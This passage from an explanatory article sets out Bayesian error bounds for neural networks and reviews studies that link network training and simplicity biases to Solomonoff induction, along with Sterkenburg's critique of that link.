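The post then replaces programs with the parameters of a neural network, the numbers that training adjusts. The learner starts with equal belief in every point of a region of volume V and updates by Bayes' rule. Choose any setting w of the parameters and any tolerance ε. Let V(w, ε) be the volume of settings whose log-probabilities match those of w to within ε on every possible input. After n examples,

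total expected error ≤ w's total expected error + n·ε + log₂(V / V(w, ε)).

The last term corresponds to program length. If one setting in 2^1000 matches w to within ε = 0.01 bits per example, then over 10,000 examples the learner's total loss is at most 100 + 1,000 bits more than w's. A smaller ε reduces the first number and usually increases the second.

Neither bound assumes that later inputs resemble earlier ones, so both still apply if a learner sees photos of animals outdoors and then has to classify photos of animals indoors. However, the bounds limit the total extra error across all examples, and much of it could come just after the change. The second bound also assumes exact Bayesian updating, while engineers train networks by making many small adjustments to a single set of weights.

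### Neural networks trained on random programs

In 2024, Grau-Moya and colleagues tried to train neural networks to behave like Solomonoff induction. They ran random programs on a universal machine, stopped each after a fixed number of steps, and trained networks to predict the next symbol of the output. A network that minimises log loss on this data should predict like a Bayesian mixture of the programs. They proved that the training procedure approaches normalised Solomonoff induction as the limits on program length, time and data grow, if the network can represent the right predictions and training finds them.

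Most random programs print nothing of interest. Sampling from a different distribution over programs increased the number of interesting ones by a factor of 137, and this kind of change provably doesn't affect universality. The networks included Transformers, the design behind current language models, and LSTMs, an older design that reads a sequence one symbol at a time.

Larger networks did better, and large Transformers trained on the universal machine's output also did well on other kinds of sequences. The networks came closest to an ideal predictor on a simpler task, in which each symbol depends on a varying number of the symbols just before it. The best possible predictor for this task is computable, so the networks can be compared with it directly. Across 6,000 sequences of 256 symbols, the largest Transformer and the largest LSTM did as well as the ideal predictor. The networks can't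 be compared with Solomonoff induction in this way, because nobody can compute its predictions.

In a 2025 study that Sterkenburg discusses, Mingard and colleagues tested whether neural networks are biased towards simple functions before training. They set a network's parameters at random and recorded which function of yes-or-no inputs it computed. Functions that a standard compression method could describe briefly came up far more often, and a function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of description. They suggested that this bias resembles Solomonoff's prior and could help explain why trained networks do well on new data.

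Sterkenburg finds the result interesting but doubts that Solomonoff induction adds to the explanation. Every probability distribution corresponds to some way of compressing data, so every predictor favours what is simple by *some* standard. A match with one compression method shows which standard the network follows but doesn't explain why that standard suits real data. He also argues that the advice to approximate a universal predictor amounts to little more than advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. He thinks researchers would do better to ask what assumptions a method makes and when they hold.

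The finite bounds in *From SLT to AIT* support his view, because they are useful only if the chosen machine or network contains an accurate predictor with a short description. They leave open how closely the two kinds of learner resemble each other. The post conjectures that a mixture of programs can do nearly as well as a network, with a penalty for describing the network's design, and that the reverse fails for many designs. It reports an unsuccessful attempt to prove the reverse for Transformers that write out intermediate steps.

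Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a comparable experiment for logical induction in 2016. It would use standard machine learning methods to find approximately stable prices, given a narrow field of mathematics and a set of very fast traders. They regarded it as an open empirical question whether such a system would learn to respect logical patterns.
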